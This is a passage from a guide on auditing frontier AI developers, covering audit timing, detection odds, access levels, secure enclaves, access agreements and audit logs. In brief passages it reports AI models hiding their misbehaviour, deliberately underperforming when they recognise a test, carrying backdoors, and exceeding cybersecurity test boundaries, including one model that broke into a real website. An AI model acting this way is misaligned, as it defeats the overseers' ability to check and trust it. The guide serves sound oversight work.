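A fixed audit date suits anything that changes slowly and leaves records. If nobody has taken minutes at release meetings since the spring, an auditor who comes in October will find the gap. The weakness is that everyone knows the date in advance and can put things in order just for that day.

Air pollution monitoring in the United States shows how people behave when they know the date of an inspection. Many official monitors measured particles only once every six days, on dates that the government published in advance. Eric Zou, in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), used satellite readings to compare the days when the monitors were on with the days when they were off, and found about 1.6 percent more particle pollution on the off days. The gap is small, but it appeared across whole cities with many separate polluters, and a single company can prepare for a single audit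 date much more easily.

A triggered audit takes place when something has just changed. For example, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026, and its investigation at OpenAI followed the Hugging Face break-in. Release is a late trigger, though, because staff may have been using the model internally for months. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that a November proposal for legislation by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would require risk assessments earlier, before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally.

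The developer may be the only one who knows that an internal trigger has occurred. A company could describe a new model as an update, or decide that a worrying episode was too minor to count as an incident. At every visit, the auditor should therefore ask for a list of recent training runs and incidents, including minor ones, and check whether any should have prompted an earlier visit.

Triggers also put both sides under time pressure. If the launch date is fixed, the auditor has to cut the work to fit, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's Astra model. If the launch waits for the auditor, every extra day costs the developer sales.

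### How often random visits find a problem

Suppose that a problem is visible on d days a year and that an auditor makes k visits on independent random days. Each visit has a d/365 chance of landing on a bad day, and so a 1 − d/365 chance of missing. All k visits miss with probability (1 − d/365)^k. The chance of catching the problem at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − d/365)^k

Suppose engineers sometimes switch off a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, because it slows the model down, and it is off for a total of 30 days a year. An auditor who visits on four random days has about a 29% chance of finding the filter off at least once. Twelve visits raise the chance to about 64%, and the auditor would need 27 to reach 90%.

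| Days a year the problem is visible | 4 visits | 12 visits | 52 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 9% | 35% |
| 30 | 29% | 64% | 99% |
| 180 | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |

Random visits thus work well for finding lasting problems but often miss brief ones. Even weekly visits would probably miss a filter that was off for only three days a year. Software that records every change to the filter would be much more likely to catch this.

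These figures assume that the auditor notices the problem whenever it is there. An auditor who notices it only half the time has a 40% chance of catching it in 12 visits, instead of 64%. The visit days must also be random, because an auditor who never works at weekends can't catch a filter that is off only on Saturdays.

Advance notice reduces d, because d includes only the days on which the problem would still be visible when the auditor arrived. If the developer has two weeks' warning and can switch the filter back on in a minute, d can fall to zero, and then the auditor has no chance of catching the problem, however many visits they make. This doesn't require much dishonesty, since people tend to clear backlogs and update documents before visitors come. It may also happen without human involvement. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour.

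Advance notice does less harm when the evidence is hard to change. If nobody ran a required test in March, the result will still be missing in June unless someone forges it. An auditor can therefore give notice of reviews of old records that exist in several copies, and also of interviews, which need people to be available. Live settings, queues of unread alerts and lists of who has access to what are better checked without warning. An auditor with a standing login can do this remotely for far less money than a surprise office visit.

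### Evidence on surprise from other fields

The best direct test of unannounced inspections found no statistically significant difference in compliance between hospitals inspected with and without notice. In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Inspectors rated the hospitals on 113 indicators from the national accreditation programme and expected to find more failures at the unannounced inspections.

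The indicators covered organisation, patient safety and how patients move through a hospital. Much of that is hard to change in the weeks before an inspection, which may be why notice made so little difference. If so, the result fits the formula, because notice matters only for problems that staff can fix or hide before inspectors arrive. The result is still a good reason not to make every audit unannounced.

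An unannounced inspection also stops being a surprise once the inspectors arrive. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, studied Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals. Among those admitted during the week of an unannounced inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The adjusted difference was smaller, at 0.12 percentage points, but the study suggests that staff work differently while inspectors are watching. An auditor who arrives unannounced at an AI developer should therefore check the live settings in the first hour and review filed records later.

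Choosing visits at random also has a drawback. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants, assigning the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than when they chose where to go. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

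An AI auditor has few companies to choose between, but each has many teams and systems. Some visits should therefore be based on suspicion and the rest should be random, so that a team that has never attracted suspicion can't count on avoiding a visit.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has used a mix of notice periods for decades. Under its standard agreement, it gives 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at the most sensitive facilities and a week's notice at others. It may also carry out some routine inspections, chosen by random sampling, without notice. An additional protocol from 1997 gives inspectors access to more places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the same site.

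At some plants that make reactor fuel, the IAEA combines random short-notice inspections with a "mailbox". The operator regularly declares what material it holds, in a form that it can't alter later, before it knows whether an inspector is coming. The inspector compares the declaration with what is in the plant. An AI developer could do the same by depositing a weekly list of the safeguards in operation. Any mismatch would be a false statement as well as a lapse, which makes it harder to excuse. The IAEA's surprise inspections offer a working design, but nobody has measured how much diversion of nuclear material they prevent.

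Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only in AAL-4, their highest assurance level, which they consider infeasible today. But the difficult parts of that level are technical, such as verifying the hardware, and auditors need no new technology to arrive unannounced and read the alert queue.

### Permanent presence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors free office space and, once they have shown identification and complied with security and safety rules, immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's. Employees may not tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Because residents already work at the plant, they can make unannounced inspections without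 a special trip.

Residents can still misjudge warning signs. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed the information on to other NRC staff. A resident at an AI developer should send dated notes of warning signs to colleagues elsewhere, who haven't got used to those signs.

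Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed residents for AI companies. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. They would examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

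Anthropic adopted this voluntarily. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), all frontier companies would have to accept evaluators, who could come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations.

METR's team at Anthropic is the closest example of this so far, though its access is limited in ways that would be unusual for an NRC resident. Reuters reports that the team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague, but that METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic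 on something else. OpenAI's arrangements are closer to long visits. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, according to Mowshowitz, and Transluce's assessment lasts six weeks.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks six people are far too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Krell argues that the banking comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell says a team of six that also designs its own tests would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and would still leave some of them unread. Clubic reports that Anthropic concedes the parallel with banks is imperfect.

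Krell is probably right about the reading, but the NRC manages with a few residents at each plant because visiting specialists do much of the detailed work. Embedded evaluators could likewise watch for warning signs and call in outside experts on biology or computer security when they saw one. Such experts may be hard to find. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in October would have stopped evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make some of the few people able to do the job unavailable to other laboratories.

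Other critics doubt that the evaluators would be independent. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, which can create a conflict of interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Hot Air, a conservative site, claims that the available evaluators belong to the same movement as Anthropic's founders and are only legally separate from the company.

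Using government examiners would answer much of this criticism. Licensing private evaluators would help less if the developer still chose and paid them. The criticism matters more for resident examiners than for visiting ones, because people who share an office with a company's staff for years will get to know them well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant for this reason, generally to seven years.

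Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* partly attributes the gap between promised and actual access to the companies' need to protect their intellectual property, and questions whether mandatory tests and audits would carry any enforcement power. A resident who sees staff skip a safety test can report it but cannot stop the release. Amodei's November proposal would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe.

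Several members of Congress object to the plan as a whole. In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Ted Lieu welcomes access for outside evaluators but expects it to have limited effect if companies can't control their models. Ro Khanna wants a ban on self-improving AI. Embedded evaluators might be the first outsiders to learn that a company had lost control of a model, but they can't settle that disagreement.

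### Matching frequency to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a developer about as often as it changes. Governance, safety culture and security practices change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. Each training run, release or incident needs a review. The behaviour of a deployed model and the settings around it can change daily, so they need automated monitoring that records changes and raises an alarm when the system departs from its approved settings. One lead auditor would combine the results.

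Brundage and colleagues would consider risk, uncertainty and the level of assurance the audit aims for, as well as speed of change. The IAEA sets its timetable by how quickly a problem could become dangerous. It aims to detect the diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month if the material is unirradiated, and within three months if it is in spent fuel, because spent fuel needs more processing before anyone could use it in a weapon. For low-enriched uranium, the goal is a year. By the same logic, an auditor should check the security of the model weights more often than its slow rate of change suggests, because a thief needs to succeed only once.

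An audit conclusion can go out of date between visits, however often the auditor comes. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and define which changes are big enough to require a new check. The developer would tell the auditor about such changes in advance, and the conclusion would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed them. A simpler version gives every conclusion an expiry date.

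Suppose an auditor concludes on March 1 that a model's filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. On March 20, the developer replaces the filter with a cheaper one. The conclusion is still true of the old filter, but customers are now using the new one, so the conclusion lapses until the auditor has tested the new filter. Without this rule, the developer could keep citing the March result for the rest of the year.

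It is hard to decide which changes should cancel an audit's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this for AI, where updates are frequent and their effects can be subtle. Few conclusions would last a week if every update cancelled them, but a developer allowed to decide for itself would have an interest in calling most changes minor. The contract should therefore list the changes that cancel each conclusion, and the auditor should see the full list of updates, including those the developer considered too small to mention.

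More frequent checking costs more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit at their lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take from several weeks to a few months. An audit at the next level might cost $1 million or more. The continuous access needed for the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A yearly cost of $5 million would be about 1 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the Illinois audit duty covers. The developer's own staff time would be an additional cost.

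A reasonable plan for the first Illinois audits would be one thorough review a year, an extra review for each major release or serious incident, and a remote check of live settings on 12 random days. The random checks cost the least and are the easiest for a developer to refuse, so the contract should include them from the start.

### What the schedule must record

A report of "12 unannounced visits" means little if the developer knew the dates. The schedule should therefore show who chose each date, how they chose it, and everyone who knew it in advance. For random visits, the auditor can draw the dates at the start of the year and leave a sealed copy with someone outside both organisations, which also stops the auditor from quietly skipping an inconvenient visit.

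The audit record should also state when the auditor gave notice, who received it and when access began. The IAEA's additional protocol requires written notice stating the reasons for access and the planned activities. For a surprise visit to an AI developer, the hour matters as well as the date, because if the auditor arrives at nine and waits in reception until four, staff have had most of a working day to prepare.

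Postponements need equally careful records, because each one turns a surprise visit into an announced one. An entry might record that the auditor asked for access to the alert queue at 9:10 on March 3, that the head of security asked for a delay until March 5 because the engineer responsible was travelling, and that the auditor agreed but read the access list the same day. The reason may be good, but the auditor will want to know if the developer gives the same one for every randomly chosen date.

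The schedule also has to include triggers that did not lead to a visit. If the developer released a model in June and no auditor came, the entry should record who decided against a review and why. The schedule also has to list lapsed conclusions, with the date of the change, the date the auditor heard about it and the date of the new check. The time between the first and last dates is how long the public was relying on an outdated result.

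## Agreeing what the auditor may see

The access clause in the Illinois Act mentions only materials, so the auditor and developer have to agree on interviews, system logins and other access themselves. Their agreement limits what the auditor can conclude. For example, an auditor who arrives unannounced will learn little if their login gives access only to the public product.

### Access to the models

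The narrowest form of access is black-box access, in which the auditor sends requests to a model through an ordinary interface and reads its answers, as a customer does. This can prove that a model is dangerous, for example if the auditor gets it to write working attack code. Failing to find a danger is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, since the auditor may have asked in the wrong way. Brundage and colleagues also report that providers sometimes switch to a weaker model without notice when demand is high, so the auditor can't always be sure which model answered.

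When a model refuses a request, the auditor needs to know whether the model is unable to help or only trained not to. Developers can provide a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, including harmful ones, and can switch off the separate filters that screen requests and answers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside teams working on cybersecurity and biology tested its models with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows what an attacker would gain by getting around them.

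Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor who reads it may discover that a model recognised a test and deliberately did badly, which may not be clear from the answers alone. An auditor can also use the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word to calculate how likely a certain harmful answer is, even if it is too rare to show up reliably in testing. If a model gives that answer once in 10,000 attempts, for example, an auditor who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. This partial view of the model's workings is called grey-box access. It may include fine-tuning, in which the auditor trains the model further on their own examples to find out how dangerous it could become.

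White-box access lets an auditor examine the whole model, including its weights and its activations, the numbers the network computes as it handles a request. Researchers can search the activations for signs of deception or of abilities that the model's answers don't reveal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that, in openly available models, white-box methods have exposed harmful behaviour that questioning missed. They wrote in January that outside evaluators had not yet tried these methods on closed models. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) give a somewhat different account in *Double Blind Evals*, writing that evaluators with close ties to a developer sometimes get direct access to weights, though most others struggle to get it.

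### Access to the company

Training records show what went into a model. If a developer says it removed papers on making viruses more dangerous, the auditor can search the training data for them. Computing records help with the harder task of finding models the company hasn't disclosed. The auditor adds up the computing time the company had available and subtracts what it used for the training runs and services it has declared. A large remainder could point to a hidden model or to poor bookkeeping. Brundage and colleagues warn that this accounting is difficult, and that auditors at the lower assurance levels will probably have to rely on the company's figures without verifying them.

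Decision records include release checklists, meeting minutes, approval emails and messages in which staff raised concerns. They can show who knew what before a release. Incident files show whether safeguards failed in use and whether anyone fixed the cause. Interviews can reveal habits that no document mentions, such as filling in the release checklist after the launch. Interviews are weak evidence by themselves, because people misremember and may worry about their jobs, but they help the auditor decide which records to ask for next.

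These kinds of access are poor substitutes for one another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which is very hard to find through an ordinary interface even with the full training data. Similarly, testing a model cannot show whether the manager who approved its release had read the results.

The auditor also has to choose which models to examine. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that assess one system correctly but give a false picture of the company. The best-known product may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions is not. Strong protection around the public service also achieves little if a thief can copy the weights from a badly guarded research server. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of every model, including internal versions and those made for single customers, before deciding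 which to examine.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that combine access, time and method. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Ordinary interface to several versions, with reasoning, word probabilities and filters on or off; some documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
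| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key models; samples of training and test logs; computing and decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Carelessness; broken rules in the areas examined; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
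| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they might confirm that staff followed the release rule for a particular model. The auditor makes a serious attempt to rule out lying only at AAL-3 and above.

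Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Illinois does not use these levels. But an auditor who has to decide whether a company follows its own safety framework will need something close to AAL-2, because at AAL-1 they can't tell whether daily practice matches the documents.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

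The forecast for AAL-2 looks about right on access, since METR's access at Anthropic in some respects goes beyond the AAL-2 list. But an AAL-2 audit must also repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the audited model is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors at this level to be accredited, and California has until May 2027 just to publish its criteria for designating auditors.

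Reaching AAL-3 by early 2027 seems unlikely. It calls for several accredited auditors with access to everything, and METR's team can't see model architecture, which white-box access would include.

### What "appropriate" access means in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but doesn't list what that includes. Charnock and colleagues try to specify this with three Access Levels (ALs), which are separate from the AALs and describe only what the evaluator receives.

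AL1 gives the evaluator black-box access, including the model's reasoning and versions without safeguards. The evaluator also receives the developer's standing instructions to the model, an outline of the dangerous topics in its training data, and details of its safeguards. AL2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. AL3 adds activations, a breakdown of the training data and complete internal test reports. The first two levels allow at least 20 business days and AL3 allows more.

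Charnock and colleagues match one level to each of the Code's three standards of appropriate practice. AL1 corresponds to "best practice" and might suit a minor update. AL2 corresponds to "the state of the art" and suits a large jump in ability. AL3 corresponds to "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 today without much security risk.

This interpretation comes from independent researchers, and the European Commission may read the word differently. Charnock and colleagues based the levels on publicly known practice, which they expect to change, and they caution that following best practice may not be enough to comply. Even at their lowest level, evaluators would get far more time than the week or so Anthropic gave outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

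The scheme is still useful as a checklist to attach to a contract, because a developer that agrees to "AL2 access" has promised something specific. But it covers tests for dangerous capabilities, so an Illinois auditor would have to add minutes, approvals and interviews about release decisions.

### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that assessors need documents, test results and sometimes access to a model, but says that developers should provide "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights. It also says that assessors should show they can protect confidential information before they receive any. This position covers assessments of models and expressly excludes broader audits and checks of legal compliance.

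Theft is the most serious worry. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and each additional person with access gives a thief another possible route to them. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

Auditors could pass trade secrets to rivals, including secrets they learn indirectly. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities the model assigns to words. Privacy law can restrict who sees users' conversations or personal information in training data, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing some technical material.

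Some test records are themselves hazardous, such as a transcript of a model explaining how to handle a pathogen. Testing models without safeguards is also dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testers had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. The testing conditions and the models' growing abilities both contributed to the incidents.

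These are good reasons for care, but "the minimum necessary" is a difficult rule to apply in an audit. It works when the auditor has a specific question, such as whether a certain test took place. An auditor looking for unreported problems can't say in advance which files will matter, so a developer that decides what is necessary also controls what the auditor can discover. The agreement should therefore let the auditor choose what to examine and the developer choose how to show it safely.

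### Safe ways to show secrets

The simplest method is for the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, under a stricter confidentiality agreement than the rest of the team. Reading on the premises suits minutes and descriptions of hazardous tests, which a person can read in an afternoon, but it works badly for millions of log entries, which an auditor needs software to search.

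The developer can lend the auditor a monitored laptop, with an account that opens only the agreed systems and expires on a set date. If someone leaks a file, the access records will show who opened it. But the developer can also watch the audit as it happens. For example, a release team that sees the auditor open the March test results has time to prepare an explanation. The access records should therefore go to a small security group that may not discuss them with the teams under audit.

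Companies negotiating a merger face a similar problem, because each must examine the other's secrets while they are still competitors. They use clean rooms, which are isolated places or computer systems for studying confidential material, and clean teams, whose members may see the material but take no part in decisions where they could exploit it. An audit firm with enough qualified staff could likewise bar anyone who has seen one developer's model design from work on its rivals.

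A secure enclave is a protected area inside a computer, and it can keep each side's secrets from the other. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. Using a secret key that the manufacturer built in, the chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software running inside. A test then takes four steps:

1. The developer and the auditor each check the fingerprint, to make sure that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
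2. The developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test questions, both encrypted.
3. Both sides approve the code that will run the test.
4. The enclave runs it, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train a model to answer them. Both still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the company running the computer are not colluding against them.

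OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small pilot in which GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, of which moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a joint test, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not protect any real secrets.

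In a 2026 pilot of double-blind evaluation, Google DeepMind supplied a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, tested it with questions that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had previously relied on contracts and promises not to record the questions.

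The technical report on the 2026 pilot, written mostly by Google and OpenMined staff, openly describes the pilot's weaknesses. Engineers could not easily rebuild the model from open software, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code that handled AVERI's questions. Google also provided the service that signed and verified the fingerprint. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but a more suspicious auditor might not have. The test also ran on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many.

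Enclaves can therefore protect test questions, but the auditor still has to check that the developer loaded the same model that its customers use. Enclaves also don't replace interviews with engineers about a release.

### Writing the access agreement

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The agreements cover tests before a model's release rather than full audits, and OpenAI's later terms may differ, but the excerpts are still a good guide to the clauses an auditor should read closely.

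OpenAI lets testers publish non-commercial research only after it has reviewed the work and approved it in writing. According to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company also had the final say on how its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, described the testers' work. An auditor who accepted such terms could not promise readers an independent report. The audit agreement should let the developer only correct facts and request specific redactions.

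OpenAI's definition of confidential information covers the tester's own work, the terms of the agreement and anything the tester learns about the company. Read literally, it prevents testers from telling readers what restrictions they worked under. An audit agreement should exempt the facts that readers need to judge the audit, such as its scope, dates, payment and publication terms.

Testers may use confidential information only to perform their services for OpenAI. This restriction could stop an auditor from showing working papers to a body that inspects auditors, so an audit agreement should expressly allow such disclosure.

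**Duration.** In one excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain secret. A developer might call most of what an auditor sees a trade secret, so it should have to mark trade secrets when it hands them over, while both sides can still discuss whether the label is fair.

**Disclosure to the authorities.** A tester may disclose information when a law or court order requires it, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception does not cover an auditor who discovers an urgent danger that no law requires them to report. Unless another law protects them, they need a clause that allows them to warn the authorities.

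OpenAI says it offers to pay all its testers, in money or in free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Illinois will also require that audit fees not depend on the results.

The excerpts deal mostly with secrecy. An audit agreement must also cover access itself, including:

- the models, systems and period in scope, with a way to extend the scope if the auditor finds something unexpected
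- the people on the audit team, what each may open and when their access ends
- how soon the developer must answer a request, and who is responsible for answering
- a promise not to train models on the auditor's tests, which Brundage and colleagues say companies often decline to give
- where the auditor keeps notes, and for how long
- the grounds on which the developer may withdraw access, so that it can't do so because of an unwelcome finding
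- an independent mediator to help settle disputes quickly

The developer may still refuse some requests. The agreement should let the auditor log each refusal and state in the report how it affects the conclusion.

### An example: no release without a safety review

Suppose a developer claims that every model it released in 2028 had a safety review first. The evidence for this claim is in the company's records rather than its models.

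The auditor and the developer first have to agree on what key terms mean. "Model" might include every update or only new products, and "released" might include use by the company's own staff. A "safety review" could be a month of testing or just a signature on a form. If the safety framework defines these terms, the auditor should use its definitions. Otherwise the two sides should agree on written definitions before anyone examines the records, because the developer will be tempted to choose whichever meaning fits the results.

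The auditor then needs a complete list of releases from people other than the safety team, and must look for the review that belongs to each release. Starting from the safety team's folder of reviews would miss any model that was released without one.

| What the auditor asks | Records needed | What would contradict the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Which models did the company release? | Deployment logs, customer bills, contracts for custom versions | A release with no matching review |
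| Did a review take place? | The review report and the original test results | A report with no tests behind it |
| Did it finish before the release? | Time of approval, and time of the first customer's access | Approval after customers had access |
| Did staff review the version they released? | Version numbers, later training runs, filter settings | Further training or weaker filters after the review |
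| Could the review have stopped the release? | Minutes, messages, separate interviews with the reviewer and the release manager | A launch decision that ignored the results |

To test a claim that every release was reviewed, the auditor should check all of them if possible, because a single exception makes the claim false. Suppose there were 40 releases and two had no review. An auditor who picked ten at random would miss both 56% of the time (30/40 × 29/39).

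Suppose the company lists 40 releases and has a review for each, but its bills show a 41st, a version for one bank with a filter turned down so that the bank's security team could study attack code. The product manager says this was a change of settings rather than a new model. If the agreed definition of a release includes any version with weaker safeguards, the claim is false. If it doesn't, the claim may be true, but the auditor should tell readers that the claim doesn't cover such versions.

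If the auditor finds no exceptions, they can conclude that every release they identified from the deployment logs and bills had a completed review before customers got access. This is narrower than the developer's claim, because at AAL-2 the auditor can't rule out a release that the company kept out of both sets of records. To rule that out, they would need the continuous monitoring of AAL-3.

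## Keeping the audit log and working papers

An auditor should keep the audit log separate from the working papers, because many people need to know what happened and when, but few should see the evidence and reasoning in the papers. The log can refer to a sensitive document by number without repeating its contents.

### What to write in the log

The auditor should write each entry on the day of the visit, before memories fade.

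| Field | What to write | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | Start and end, with the time zone | Readers can tell how long the auditor had, and whether evidence arrived before or after the conclusion |
| People present | Everyone from both sides, with their roles, including silent observers | An engineer may answer differently with a company lawyer in the room |
| Place or account | The room, or the login and device | Someone can compare the entry with door and login records |
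| Model version and settings | The exact version, safeguards, tools and limits | A small change in any of these can change a test result |
| Documents seen | Number, version, date of last change, pages read | The developer may edit the document later |
| Questions asked | The question and a short answer | Readers can tell whether the auditor raised an issue or missed it |
| Requests refused or delayed | Dates of request and reply, who refused, the reason | A gap in the evidence may be the developer's doing or the auditor's |
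| Changes of scope | What changed, who proposed it and why | Narrowing an audit can keep a weak area out of the report |
| Comments on drafts | The comment, the auditor's answer, any change to the text | Readers can tell a correction from pressure |

The model's settings need the most detail. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report a model's reasoning setting, tools, safeguards, budget and "harness", the software that gives the model its instructions and lets it act. It cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. If the log records only that a model failed a hacking test, readers can't tell whether it would have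 passed with a larger budget.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), also recommends recording which company served the model and the exact version of the test code. Evaluators should also label each run as debugging, development or final, and record the settings they tried and discarded. Otherwise someone could present a lucky practice run as the final result.

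The auditor should log the settings they checked as well as those they intended. During a set of hacking exercises in July 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, told OpenAI models that they had no internet access. OpenAI disclosed that a configuration error had left the connection open, and that one model broke into a real website whose name happened to match the exercise's fictional target. If Irregular's staff had written "internet off" in a log, the entry would have been false even though they believed it. Trying to open an outside page before the test would probably have exposed the error.

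The reason for a refusal matters as much as its date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and nobody can judge the justification later if the auditor didn't write it down. They also want companies to have set opportunities to correct facts and respond to preliminary conclusions, and they want the final audit record to include those responses where appropriate.

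Recording interviews needs more care, because the developer may read the log. An employee who speaks in confidence should appear under a code, with the key kept in the working papers. The exact hour of the interview could still identify the employee, so the developer's copy might show only the week.

### A specimen log

The four entries below come from an imaginary audit of a developer that claims to have reviewed every model before releasing it. They concern K4, a model the developer released on May 30, 2028.

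| Entry | Time and place | People | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 6, 2029, 09:40–11:15, reading room at the developer's office | Auditors Osei and Brandt; release manager; company lawyer | Read K4's release checklist, REL-231, version 3, all four pages, last changed June 2, 2028. Osei asked why it changed three days after the release. Release manager: to correct a typing error. The lawyer allowed notes but no copies. |
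| 15 | February 6, 11:30, by email | Brandt; the developer's general counsel | Request 22: version 2 of REL-231, and minutes of the release meeting on May 29, 2028. Due February 8. On February 9, counsel supplied version 2 and refused the minutes because they contain legal advice. Brandt offered to read them with the advice covered. Counsel refused on February 12. Effect on the conclusion: working paper 31. |
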